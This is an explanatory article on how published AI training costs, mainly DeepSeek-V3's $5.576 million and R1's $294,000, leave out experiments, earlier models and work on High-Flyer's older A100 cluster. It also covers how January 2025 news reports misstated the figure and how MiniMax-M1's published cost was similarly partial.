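# Hidden compute: how chips a developer already owns contribute to AI models reported as cheap to train

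## What a published training cost counts

Hidden compute is the computing behind an AI model that its published training cost leaves out, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it. The published cost of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually covers only the final training run, meaning the run or runs that directly produced the released model. It leaves out the experiments, smaller and earlier models, generated data and abandoned attempts that came before. Developers often do this earlier work on chips that they or their parent companies bought years before.

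DeepSeek-V3 made the subject famous. DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, whose controlling shareholder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a language model with test results close to those of the leading American models, and gave its training cost as $5.576 million.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The figure, from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is a number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed price per GPU-hour. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. DeepSeek counted the hours for three stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Context extension then trains it to handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens for V3. Post-training uses example answers, and rewards for good ones, to make the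 model a usable assistant. The chip was the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and V3 went through 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2.664 million GPU-hours. The other stages add little:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
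| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek ran the job on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing 2.664 million GPU-hours by 2,048 gives 1,301 hours, or about 54 days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, reports a measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens also takes about 54 days. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other.

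Outsiders can also compare the hours with the amount of arithmetic the model needed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, so pre-training needed roughly 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues' own count of 250 billion FLOP per token gives a slightly higher total, 3.7 × 10^24.

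In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI calculated that the rule-of-thumb total implied a utilisation of about 23%, utilisation being the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. If DeepSeek had understated its hours, the implied utilisation would be suspiciously high, because the same arithmetic would have to fit into less chip time. Since 23% is modest, the analyst found no evidence of underreporting and was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much. Zhao and colleagues give a utilisation of 43.7% or 38.9%, depending on how one counts the operations in the model's attention layers. Most of the gap arises because they measured against the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's analyst used the much higher peak for 8-bit numbers.

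So the figure is credible for what it covers. Directly after the total, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the costs include only V3's "official training" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a model to measure its effect. The report describes several that its cost table does not list, including tests of V3's method for spreading work evenly across its experts and a comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit training.

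### January 2025

The number circulated for a month before markets reacted to it. On the day V3 was released, the programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, took the figure to mean that one could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. By Monday, 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot had topped Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% that day, and the company lost $592.7 billion in market value, a one-day record for a Wall Street stock.

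News coverage that day altered the claim in small steps. *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters, reported that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on "training", but left out the exclusion. An AFP story in Fortune, *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", and compared this with the billions that American technology giants had put into AI. DealStreetAsia's *China's DeepSeek sows doubts on Big Tech's billion-dollar AI spending* described the sum as the cost "to build an AI model". SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) attributed the $5.6 million to a different model, R1, although DeepSeek had given no cost for R1's extra training.

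Some writers did mention the exclusion. Ben Thompson, in his newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that DeepSeek had been clear about it. The German technology site Heise, in *DeepSeek*, printed the sentence in full and described the rental costs as hypothetical. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared the headlines to presenting the cost of one part in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

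It is unclear how much of the $592.7 billion loss resulted from leaving out the clause about excluded costs. The training cost was already public, while R1 and the app were new. Reuters also described a broader worry that cheap Chinese models would threaten the AI leaders and reduce demand for chips. Even an investor who had read the exclusion might have worried about how cheap the final run was.

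### The run, the model and the company

Three different quantities hide behind the phrase "what the model cost".

Final-run compute is what DeepSeek's table counts: 2.788 million GPU-hours.

Development compute is all the computing that went into making the model, including experiments, failed runs, data generation and tests. DeepSeek's report gives no figure for it. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, guessed in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that compute for V3's pre-training experiments was likely two to four times the reported number. He had no data from inside DeepSeek and based his guess on common practice, in which a laboratory tries ideas in thousands of small runs before it commits to a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for one release, Tülu 3,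 and only one of those would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

A company's spending covers chips, staff, electricity and buildings, both for every model it makes and for answering users' queries. Lambert estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. He noted that V3's report lists 139 technical authors. He said his estimate had wide error bars because he did not know Chinese business costs or whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips.

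For an American comparison, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the hardware and energy for the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million, and that the hardware for its whole development cost $90 million. To get the second figure, they assumed that development took between 1.2 and 4 times the final run's compute, with a median of 2.2, based on scattered evidence from earlier models. Neither figure includes staff. Across the four models they studied this way, research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of development cost, and energy only 2% to 6%.

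The AFP story mixed these categories by comparing the cost of one Chinese model's final training run with American companies' total AI investment, which pays for many models and for serving them to customers. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and attribute a company's entire spending on chips to one model. That overstates the model's cost, because the chips do other work before, during and after the run.

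### Rent, purchase and chips already paid for

DeepSeek's table assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, and the calculation is the same whether or not DeepSeek paid rent. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. An owner could price the same run in at least two other ways.

At Lambert's market price of $30,000 per H100, buying the cluster's 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by another 1.23 to include networking, which brings the cluster to roughly $124 million.

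The other is the amortised cost, the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as better ones appear, at a rate that leaves them worth 72% of their price after a year. Their formula is

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to 318 chip-years. For new chips at $30,000 that makes about $3 million, or about $6 million with servers and networking included, before electricity. The inputs are crude (an H800 in China may have cost more or less than an H100 elsewhere, and the chips may not have been new), but they land near DeepSeek's own $5.576 million. Two dollars an hour was a reasonable charge for eight weeks' use of the machines. It says very little about the money that a developer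 needs before it can start. On these figures V3's cluster cost about twenty times what the run used up, and the ratio for GPT-4 was much the same: Cottier and colleagues put the purchase of its hardware at $800 million, against $40 million for the run. They also found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as amortisation on average, and they expected rent to overstate what owners really pay.

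Even after a chip is paid for, using it has an opportunity cost as well as a power bill. The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of the best other thing the chip could have done in that time. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share their chips, according to Patel and colleagues, and use them for trading, research, training and answering users. An hour spent on V3 was unavailable for any other work. The opportunity cost falls to nearly nothing only if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. For a company that cannot easily buy more chips, as under the American export controls on China, an hour may well be worth more than the market rent.

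Rent is therefore a rough measure of opportunity cost, and it varies. In EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions for mid-October 2026 was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. V3's GPU-hours, on a nearly identical chip, would cost $7.6 million at the first rate and $9.8 million at the second. Rents don't always fall as chips age, either. Figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show that even six-year-old A100 chips rented for more than at the start of 2026. An owner who trained on old A100s later that year gave up more rental income per hour than in January, though no one would still count the chips as current spending. Because rents vary, GPU-hours on a named chip are a better record of what a run used than dollars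 are.

### Experiments that serve several models

Even if DeepSeek published a list of every experiment it had ever run, readers would still have to decide which ones to count as part of the cost of V3.

Two of V3's main components had already proved effective in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2: multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and DeepSeekMoE, the company's version of the mixture-of-experts design. Suppose the attention research cost $6 million, an invented figure, and three models used the result: V2, V3 and R1. An accountant could charge the full amount to V2, the model for which the engineers did the work, and nothing to V3. An equal split would charge $2 million to each model, and a split in proportion to the size of each final run would charge more to V3 than to V2. Each method accounts for the full $6 million, and none of them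 is wrong. Under an equal split, V3's share would even fall after its release, from $3 million to $2 million, when R1 came out. The cost of failed experiments is harder to assign because they belong to no single model, although the engineers learned from them what to leave out of all three.

No accounting rule separates the costs of V3 and R1 well, because each model was used to train the other. R1 was built on V3's pre-training. Epoch AI's analyst put the additional training for R1 at around $1 million, so R1 cost either around $1 million or more than $6 million, depending on whether V3's cost is included. DeepSeek also used a model of the R1 series to generate reasoning examples for V3's post-training. Its table lists 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage but has no entry for training the model that produced the examples. Including the full cost of each model in the other's would count the same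 chip time twice.

How much earlier research a training cost should include depends on who is using the figure. When DeepSeek was deciding whether to go ahead with V3, it already had V2's results, so it needed to count only what V3 would add. A newcomer who wanted a model as good as V3, without V2 or a published report to learn from, would also have had to pay for the earlier research.

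## How chips already owned contribute to a later model

DeepSeek had a head start on that earlier research because its parent fund, High-Flyer, already owned thousands of chips. In 2021, two years before it launched DeepSeek, High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100 and H800. V3's cost table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out any work done on the A100s towards V3.

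### High-Flyer's A100 cluster

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili, 2023), Liang's first public interview, records his account of how the fund went from a single chip to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Once it had more than a few hundred, commercial data centres could no longer meet its needs, so it built its own server room. Yu describes two machines, Firefly I and Firefly II. The first had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, two years later, had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan, roughly $155 million at 2021 exchange rates. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand before the United States restricted their export to China.

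Liang told Yu that a purely quantitative investor would need "just a few cards", and he compared buying the cluster to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, had convinced him that progress would take a lot of computing. But High-Flyer also used its chips to study how to model financial markets, so it did not reserve the whole cluster for language models.

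*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the fund's engineers, describes a cluster of about 1,250 servers, each with eight A100s in the plug-in card version with 40 gigabytes of memory. In tests of basic arithmetic, these servers reached 83% of the speed of Nvidia's own A100 servers at 60% of the price. A simpler network helped bring the cost of the whole cluster down to half that of the Nvidia equivalent. The engineers had designed it for models with fewer than a billion parameters, typical of image recognition at the time, and they added faster links between pairs of chips when large language models arrived.

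Once High-Flyer had paid for the cluster, running it was cheap. Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year, which would be 10 million yuan, or $1.5 million. That looks low. An and colleagues give a power draw of just over 3 megawatts, or about 26 million kilowatt-hours a year. Electricity would have to cost less than 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour for 10 million yuan to cover that, and nothing would be left for maintenance. But even at three times Liang's figure, a year of power and maintenance for all 10,000 chips would have cost less than V3's headline figure.

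The engineers also wrote a scheduler, the HAI Platform, that shares the cluster among many users. When another job needs the chips, the scheduler signals the running job to save its state and stop, and that job resumes from there later. An and colleagues credit this with 99% utilisation, by which they seem to mean that a chip has a job 99% of the time. A chip can have a job all the time and still run at only a third of its peak speed.

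Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek began without much money or many chips, according to a transcript published in Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed a version of the transcript with a warning that software had produced it from a recording, that names and numbers might be wrong, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. But in 2023 Liang had told Yu that DeepSeek already had computing power and a team of engineers. The two descriptions may both be fair, since 10,000 A100s were a lot for a Chinese company (Yu cites a count of no more than five with that many GPUs) but few compared with what the leading American companies had. The 2023 interview is better evidence of the cluster's size because the engineers' paper confirms it.

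### From stockpile to model

Liang told Yu that research needs more chips than imitation does. A company that only wants to replicate a published model can do so in a few attempts, he said, while research requires "all kinds of experiments and comparisons". In 2026, he estimated that training a model as large as the current leaders' would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, which drew on the same investor meeting. He also said there, according to Huxiu's summary, that China's shortage of AI talent is fundamentally a shortage of computing, because researchers with fewer chips get fewer chances to experiment.

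Tests of architecture are the best-documented experiments behind V3. During training, V3 learns to predict the next token and also the one after it. Before adopting this, DeepSeek trained a 15.7-billion-parameter model twice on 1.33 trillion tokens, once with the extra prediction and once without. It then repeated the comparison with a 228.7-billion-parameter model and 540 billion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the extra prediction raised most scores. In the larger pair, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a point. DeepSeek tested expert balancing and 8-bit arithmetic with the same kind of paired runs.

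Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run sizes DeepSeek published give the approximate compute for each run. The smaller models activate 2.4 billion parameters per token and the larger ones 20.9 billion.

| Test | Runs | Compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an extra token | 2 small, 2 large | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Balancing work among experts | 2 small, 2 large | 1.8 × 10^23 | 6% |
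| 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic | 2 small, 2 large | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8% |
| A coarser 8-bit method, which failed | 1 small | 0.04 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Total | 13 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 19% |

At V3's training speed, the total comes to about half a million H800-hours. It would be lower if one run was used in two comparisons, and it leaves out some tests on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters for which DeepSeek gave no token counts. Lambert's guess of two to four times the compute of the final run is 10 to 20 times this total. If he is right, DeepSeek published only a small part of what it tried.

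Much of the remainder could be scaling-law work. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of small runs, often of the form

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the compute spent, and E, a and b are constants that the small runs determine. Researchers extend the curve to estimate how a much larger run will turn out, or fit similar curves to choose settings such as the learning rate. DeepSeek's first general language-model paper, *DeepSeek LLM* (January 2024), used scaling laws to guide the training of models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. For V3, the company lists the settings it chose without the runs that led to them. In Interconnects, Lambert pictured the thousands of small runs behind his guess as having 1 to 7 billion parameters, each trained on anything from the "Chinchilla" amount of data to a trillion tokens. (Chinchilla was a 2022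 study by DeepMind that recommended about 20 tokens per parameter.)

Experiments vary enormously in size, so it is hard to estimate how much compute they used from their number alone. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so a thousand such runs would use about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. A thousand runs with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens each would use 13 times as much compute as V3's pre-training.

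Choosing the training data also takes experiments. A laboratory can train copies of a small model on different mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, and keep the mixture that scores best. DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming between V2 and V3 and added more languages, but it did not publish the tests behind the new proportions. It did explain why V3 was also trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text, at a rate of one in ten. While training DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an earlier programming model, the team had found that this exercise did not harm ordinary next-token prediction.

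In that case the experiment was itself a released model, and several of V3's other parts have a similar history. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits these predecessors, all from 2024:

| Month | Model or paper | What V3 took from it |
|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeekMoE | Its version of the mixture-of-experts design |
| February | DeepSeekMath | GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning |
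| May | DeepSeek-V2 | Multi-head latent attention, and the settings for context extension |
| June | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Practice at filling gaps in text |
| August | A paper on balancing experts | The balancing method in the table of tests above |
| September | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Answers to use as training examples |

DeepSeek released the models in this list for their own sake, and people used them. Each also let the company test something V3 would need, with the expense falling under an earlier project. At least some of this work ran on High-Flyer's A100s. An and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the cluster supported training for DeepSeek's language models, and they timed a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model on up to 640 of its chips. They did not say which complete training runs took place there or how many GPU-hours each used.

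Older models can also generate training data for newer ones, a form of distillation. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used 1.5 million examples. For simple questions, role-play and creative writing, DeepSeek-V2.5 generated the answers and human annotators checked them. Examples for mathematics, code and logic took more computing to produce. DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each domain, using both example answers and reinforcement learning, then used these models to generate answers and kept the good ones.

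Old chips suit this kind of work because each copy of the model processes questions independently of the others. The main constraint is memory. At 16 bits each, V2.5's 236 billion parameters take up 472 gigabytes, while one of High-Flyer's A100 servers has 320 gigabytes. A copy would therefore fit on two servers, and the cluster has about 1,250.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers, is easy to try out on small models. GRPO, the method V3 used, has the model write a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to its group:

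advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Many earlier methods needed a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect, and GRPO uses the group's average instead. DeepSeek introduced it on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, where a failed idea wastes little computing. Similarly, the company tried R1's reasoning examples on V2.5 to measure their effect. V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, but its answers became about twice as long, and DeepSeek chose V3's settings with that trade-off in mind. The company later acknowledged using A100s to prepare R1's experiments on a smaller model.

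Training software also has to be tested on chips. When many chips train one model, they must combine their results after every step, and Nvidia's standard software did this slowly on High-Flyer's cheaper servers. An and colleagues wrote software that used the servers' ordinary processors instead, which halved the training time of one image-recognition model. They then tested their language-model software on models with 13 billion and 16 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 with an in-house framework called HAI-LLM. It does not say whether the framework's code came from work on the A100 cluster, but many of the engineers on An and colleagues' 2024 paper are also V3 authors, so their experience carried over to V3 in either case.

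Failed runs are the hardest part of development for outsiders to see. DeepSeek reports that the V3 training run had no irrecoverable jumps in error and never had to return to an earlier saved state. But one earlier test, which used a simpler way of rounding numbers to 8 bits, failed. The 16-billion-parameter model in that test was trained for about 300 billion tokens and diverged, meaning its training broke down. V3 uses a finer rounding method. On the A100 cluster, An and colleagues describe memory faults that escaped the chips' error checks and sometimes ruined a run. They do not report how many hours were lost.

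Running experiments on older chips frees up time on a developer's newer ones. If V3's experiments took twice as much computing as its pre-training, the lower end of Lambert's guess, they would have occupied the 2,048 H800s for 108 days before the final run could begin. Half of the A100 cluster could do the same computation in about 140 days, leaving the H800s free for the final run or for work that only they can do. It could also test ideas for the next model during the 54 days that V3's pre-training occupied the H800s.

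### Where old chips fall short

Based on computing speed alone, 10,000 A100s could have trained V3 itself in about 35 days. The main obstacle is the network. In a large run, the chips exchange results at the end of each step, and the whole run can go no faster than the slowest chip. High-Flyer had saved money on the network. Eight A100s share one network card that carries 25 gigabytes a second, or about 3 per chip. The cluster is also split into two halves with few links between them, and the scheduler lets at most one job at a time run across both.

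An and colleagues measured how this affected their 16-billion-parameter model. Going from 40 chips to 320 cut the time per training step from 79.6 seconds to 10.7, which is 93% of a perfect speed-up. At 640 chips a step took 6.5 seconds, or 76% of perfect. V3 has about 40 times as many parameters, and its experts are spread across many servers, so tokens must travel between servers throughout the calculation. Even on the H800s, with network links of 50 gigabytes a second, communication took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek's engineers arranged for the two to happen at the same time. An and colleagues planned one network card per chip for their next mixture-of-experts cluster.

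DeepSeek could not properly test V3's arithmetic on the A100s either. It did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones, and the A100 has no circuits for this format. Engineers can imitate 8-bit rounding in software on an older chip, but they would have missed that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a maximum error of nearly 2% in a test that summed 4,096 products at a time. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the running total into a more precise format after every 128 products.

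These limits matter for most of the experiments DeepSeek published. In the table of tests above, small models trained in 16-bit arithmetic, the work A100s do best, account for at most about 15% of the compute. The rest went into 8-bit runs or models of about 229 billion parameters. A100s could have trained the large 16-bit models, though less efficiently. If the old chips contributed much to V3, they probably did so by running small unpublished experiments and generating data.

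### How much the cluster could supply

Ten thousand chips running for the 8,760 hours of a year supply 87.6 million GPU-hours. To compare these with V3's hours, one can convert them by the chips' rated peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, which are 312 trillion FLOP a second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H800. With the chips in use half the time:

87.6 million × 0.5 × (312 ÷ 989) ≈ 13.8 million H800-hours

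That is roughly five times the 2.788 million in V3's cost table.

Chips rarely reach their rated peaks, but test results from An and colleagues suggest that using those peaks to compare A100s with H800s is reasonable. Their 13-billion-parameter model processed 8.4 million tokens every 9.7 seconds on 512 A100s, or about 130 trillion operations per second per chip by the six-FLOP rule. By the same rule, V3's pre-training averaged about 340 trillion per H800. An A100 therefore did 38% as much work per second as an H800, compared with 32% based on rated peaks. With the higher ratio, the cluster's yearly supply would be six times V3's total instead of five. This check is rough because the two models differ in design.

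Occupancy and the share of chip time left for AI matter much more. The next table shows the yearly supply in millions of H800-hours, with that supply as a multiple of V3's total in brackets.

| Occupancy | All for AI | Half for AI | One fifth for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.9 (2.5×) | 3.5 (1.2×) | 1.4 (0.5×) |
| 50% | 13.8 (5.0×) | 6.9 (2.5×) | 2.8 (1.0×) |
| 99% | 27.4 (9.8×) | 13.7 (4.9×) | 5.5 (2.0×) |

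The engineers' claim of 99% supports the bottom row, and Liang's remark that trading needs only a few cards supports the left-hand column. Neither is conclusive, because the engineers did not say what period they had measured and Liang did not say how many hours High-Flyer's market research took. The answer also depends on the period chosen. In the nineteen months between DeepSeek's launch in May 2023 and the release of V3, the cluster could have supplied 22 million H800-hours at half occupancy, but DeepSeek also needed computing for its other models.

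Each figure in the table is the most that the A100s could have contributed to DeepSeek's work in a year under its assumptions, not what DeepSeek actually used. The company could have left the old chips to the fund and run every experiment for V3 on newer ones. Its 2,048 H800s alone would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a full year, of which V3's training took 2.8 million. The remaining 15.1 million hours, some of which went to answering users, are more than the A100s could supply at half occupancy, even without counting any other recent chips DeepSeek had.

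Lambert's guess for the pre-training experiments amounts to between 5 and 11 million H800-hours. Either cluster could have supplied that within a year, so his guess is feasible, but the spare capacity does not show that DeepSeek ran that many experiments.

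## What developers have said about their own costs

Outsiders depend mostly on a developer's word to learn what computation it ran. DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, have all commented on the cost of a model since V3 came out. They published no logs or invoices with their figures, so a reader has to ask what each figure covers and what the company stood to gain from it.

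### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a paper about the model in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement prices the training at $2 per H800-hour, the rate DeepSeek had used for V3:

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
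| Creating training examples | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an earlier version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no example answers to imitate. It accounts for more than two thirds of the total. DeepSeek trained R1 itself with both example answers and reinforcement learning.

*China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025), a Reuters story published by CTV News, reported that R1 had trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. That is 40,960 GPU-hours, which cost $82,000 at DeepSeek's rate of about $2 an hour. Dividing the full $294,000 by those hours would give a rate of $7.18, which is too high because the other $212,000 was for R1-Zero and the training examples.

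V3 is a much larger omission. Both R1-Zero and R1 build on its base model, but the table includes none of V3's GPU-hours. Adding them brings the total to $5.87 million, of which the stages in R1's table make up 5%. This is odd, since DeepSeek counted one of R1's predecessors and left out another. Perhaps it assumed that readers already knew what V3 had cost.

For the stages it covers, the figure is plausible. The entry for training examples is the easiest to check. In DeepSeek's online version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the finished set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. To produce that much text in 5,000 GPU-hours, each chip had to generate about 240 tokens a second. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, so this is less than 2% of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Text generation uses chips inefficiently,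 but the 5,000 GPU-hours could still have covered the wrong answers that DeepSeek generated and threw away. Fine-tuning V3 on the examples two or three times would have added only about 2,000 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training speed, so it makes little difference whether the R1 entry includes that step.

The total is less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI's analyst had estimated for R1's additional training, so outside estimates can be too high as well as too low.

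Guo and colleagues' supplement also describes experiments that have no entry in the table:

| Experiment | Model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First trials of reinforcement learning | 7 billion parameters; 16 billion (mixture of experts) | No meaningful gain on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students |
| Trials on larger models | 32 billion; 230 billion (mixture of experts) | Substantial gains |
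| Rewards for each step of an answer | Not stated | Benefit too small for the extra computing |
| Tree search through possible answers | Not stated | Repeated rounds struggled to improve the model |
| GRPO against PPO, an older method | 16 billion (mixture of experts) | PPO came close only after careful tuning |
| A reward for keeping to one language | 7 billion | More consistent language, slightly worse code |

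Most of these come without enough detail to estimate their compute. The exception is the 32-billion-parameter trial, in which DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or more than 5 million answers in all. DeepSeek's plots of R1-Zero's training also run to 10,000 steps, and R1-Zero uses 37 billion parameters per token. If R1-Zero wrote about as many answers per step, of about the same length, the Qwen run took nearly as much computing as R1-Zero's training, the most expensive item in the table. It is debatable whether the run belongs in R1's cost, because DeepSeek presents it partly as a comparison with distillation.

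### The A100 admission

DeepSeek wrote next to the cost table that it had "utilized the A100 GPUs to prepare for the experiments with a smaller model". This model had 30 billion parameters, and its promising results gave the team confidence to scale up to R1-Zero and R1.

Lawyers and historians give extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that hurts the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things. DeepSeek benefited from its reputation for cheap training, and this sentence reveals work on other chips that the $294,000 leaves out. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much one can conclude from it:

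odds of A over B after the statement = odds before × P(statement | A) ÷ P(statement | B)

Here A and B are rival hypotheses, and P(statement | A) is the probability that DeepSeek would have written the sentence if A were true. If A is that DeepSeek ran experiments for R1 on A100s, and B is that it ran none, DeepSeek would be very unlikely to have written the sentence under B. The ratio of P(statement | A) to P(statement | B) is therefore large, and A becomes much more likely. If A is instead that the experiments took 5 million A100-hours, and B is that they took 50,000, DeepSeek could have written the same sentence in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If anything, a company might be more willing to mention a small amount of extra work than a large one.

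DeepSeek's sentence about the 30-billion-parameter model is consistent with a wide range of computing use. The model may have been Qwen2.5-32B, although DeepSeek does not name it. Based on the chips' rated peak speeds, a run that used as much computing as R1-Zero would have taken about 320,000 A100-hours, or 32 hours on all 10,000 A100s in High-Flyer's cluster. A month on the whole cluster would have used 7.3 million A100-hours, equivalent to 2.3 million H800-hours, which is sixteen times the total in R1's table.

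DeepSeek's admission that it owned A100s may have done it little harm. According to CTV News, American officials had told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia had replied that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. High-Flyer had built its A100 cluster before the ban of October 2022, so by mentioning those chips DeepSeek could give a lawful account of where its early experiments had run. The Reuters story called this the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s. But An and colleagues had linked the chips to DeepSeek's language models a year earlier, so the supplement's new information was the connection to R1.

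Guo and colleagues' supplement also mentions computing that someone else paid for. DeepSeek states that V3's pre-training data came only from web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The concession is easier to believe than the denial, because only the denial serves DeepSeek's interests. OpenAI paid for the computing that generated those answers, so even a complete log of DeepSeek's GPU-hours would not include it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, quotes DeepSeek's description of this data but gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires data.

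### MiniMax-M1's $534,700

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, gives the cost of one stage of training, reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 H800s at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, so MiniMax assumed a rent of slightly over $2 per GPU-hour.

Before that stage began, MiniMax had already done far more computing. It started from MiniMax-Text-01, its earlier model with 456 billion parameters, and trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning material. Then it fine-tuned the model on example answers. M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so by the six-FLOP rule the additional pre-training took

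6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

or 63% as much as V3's entire pre-training. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on H800s, this would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.3 million at $2 an hour, six times the published figure. MiniMax may have been more or less efficient than DeepSeek, but it would have had to be six times as efficient for this step to cost no more than the reinforcement learning. The original training of MiniMax-Text-01 comes on top.

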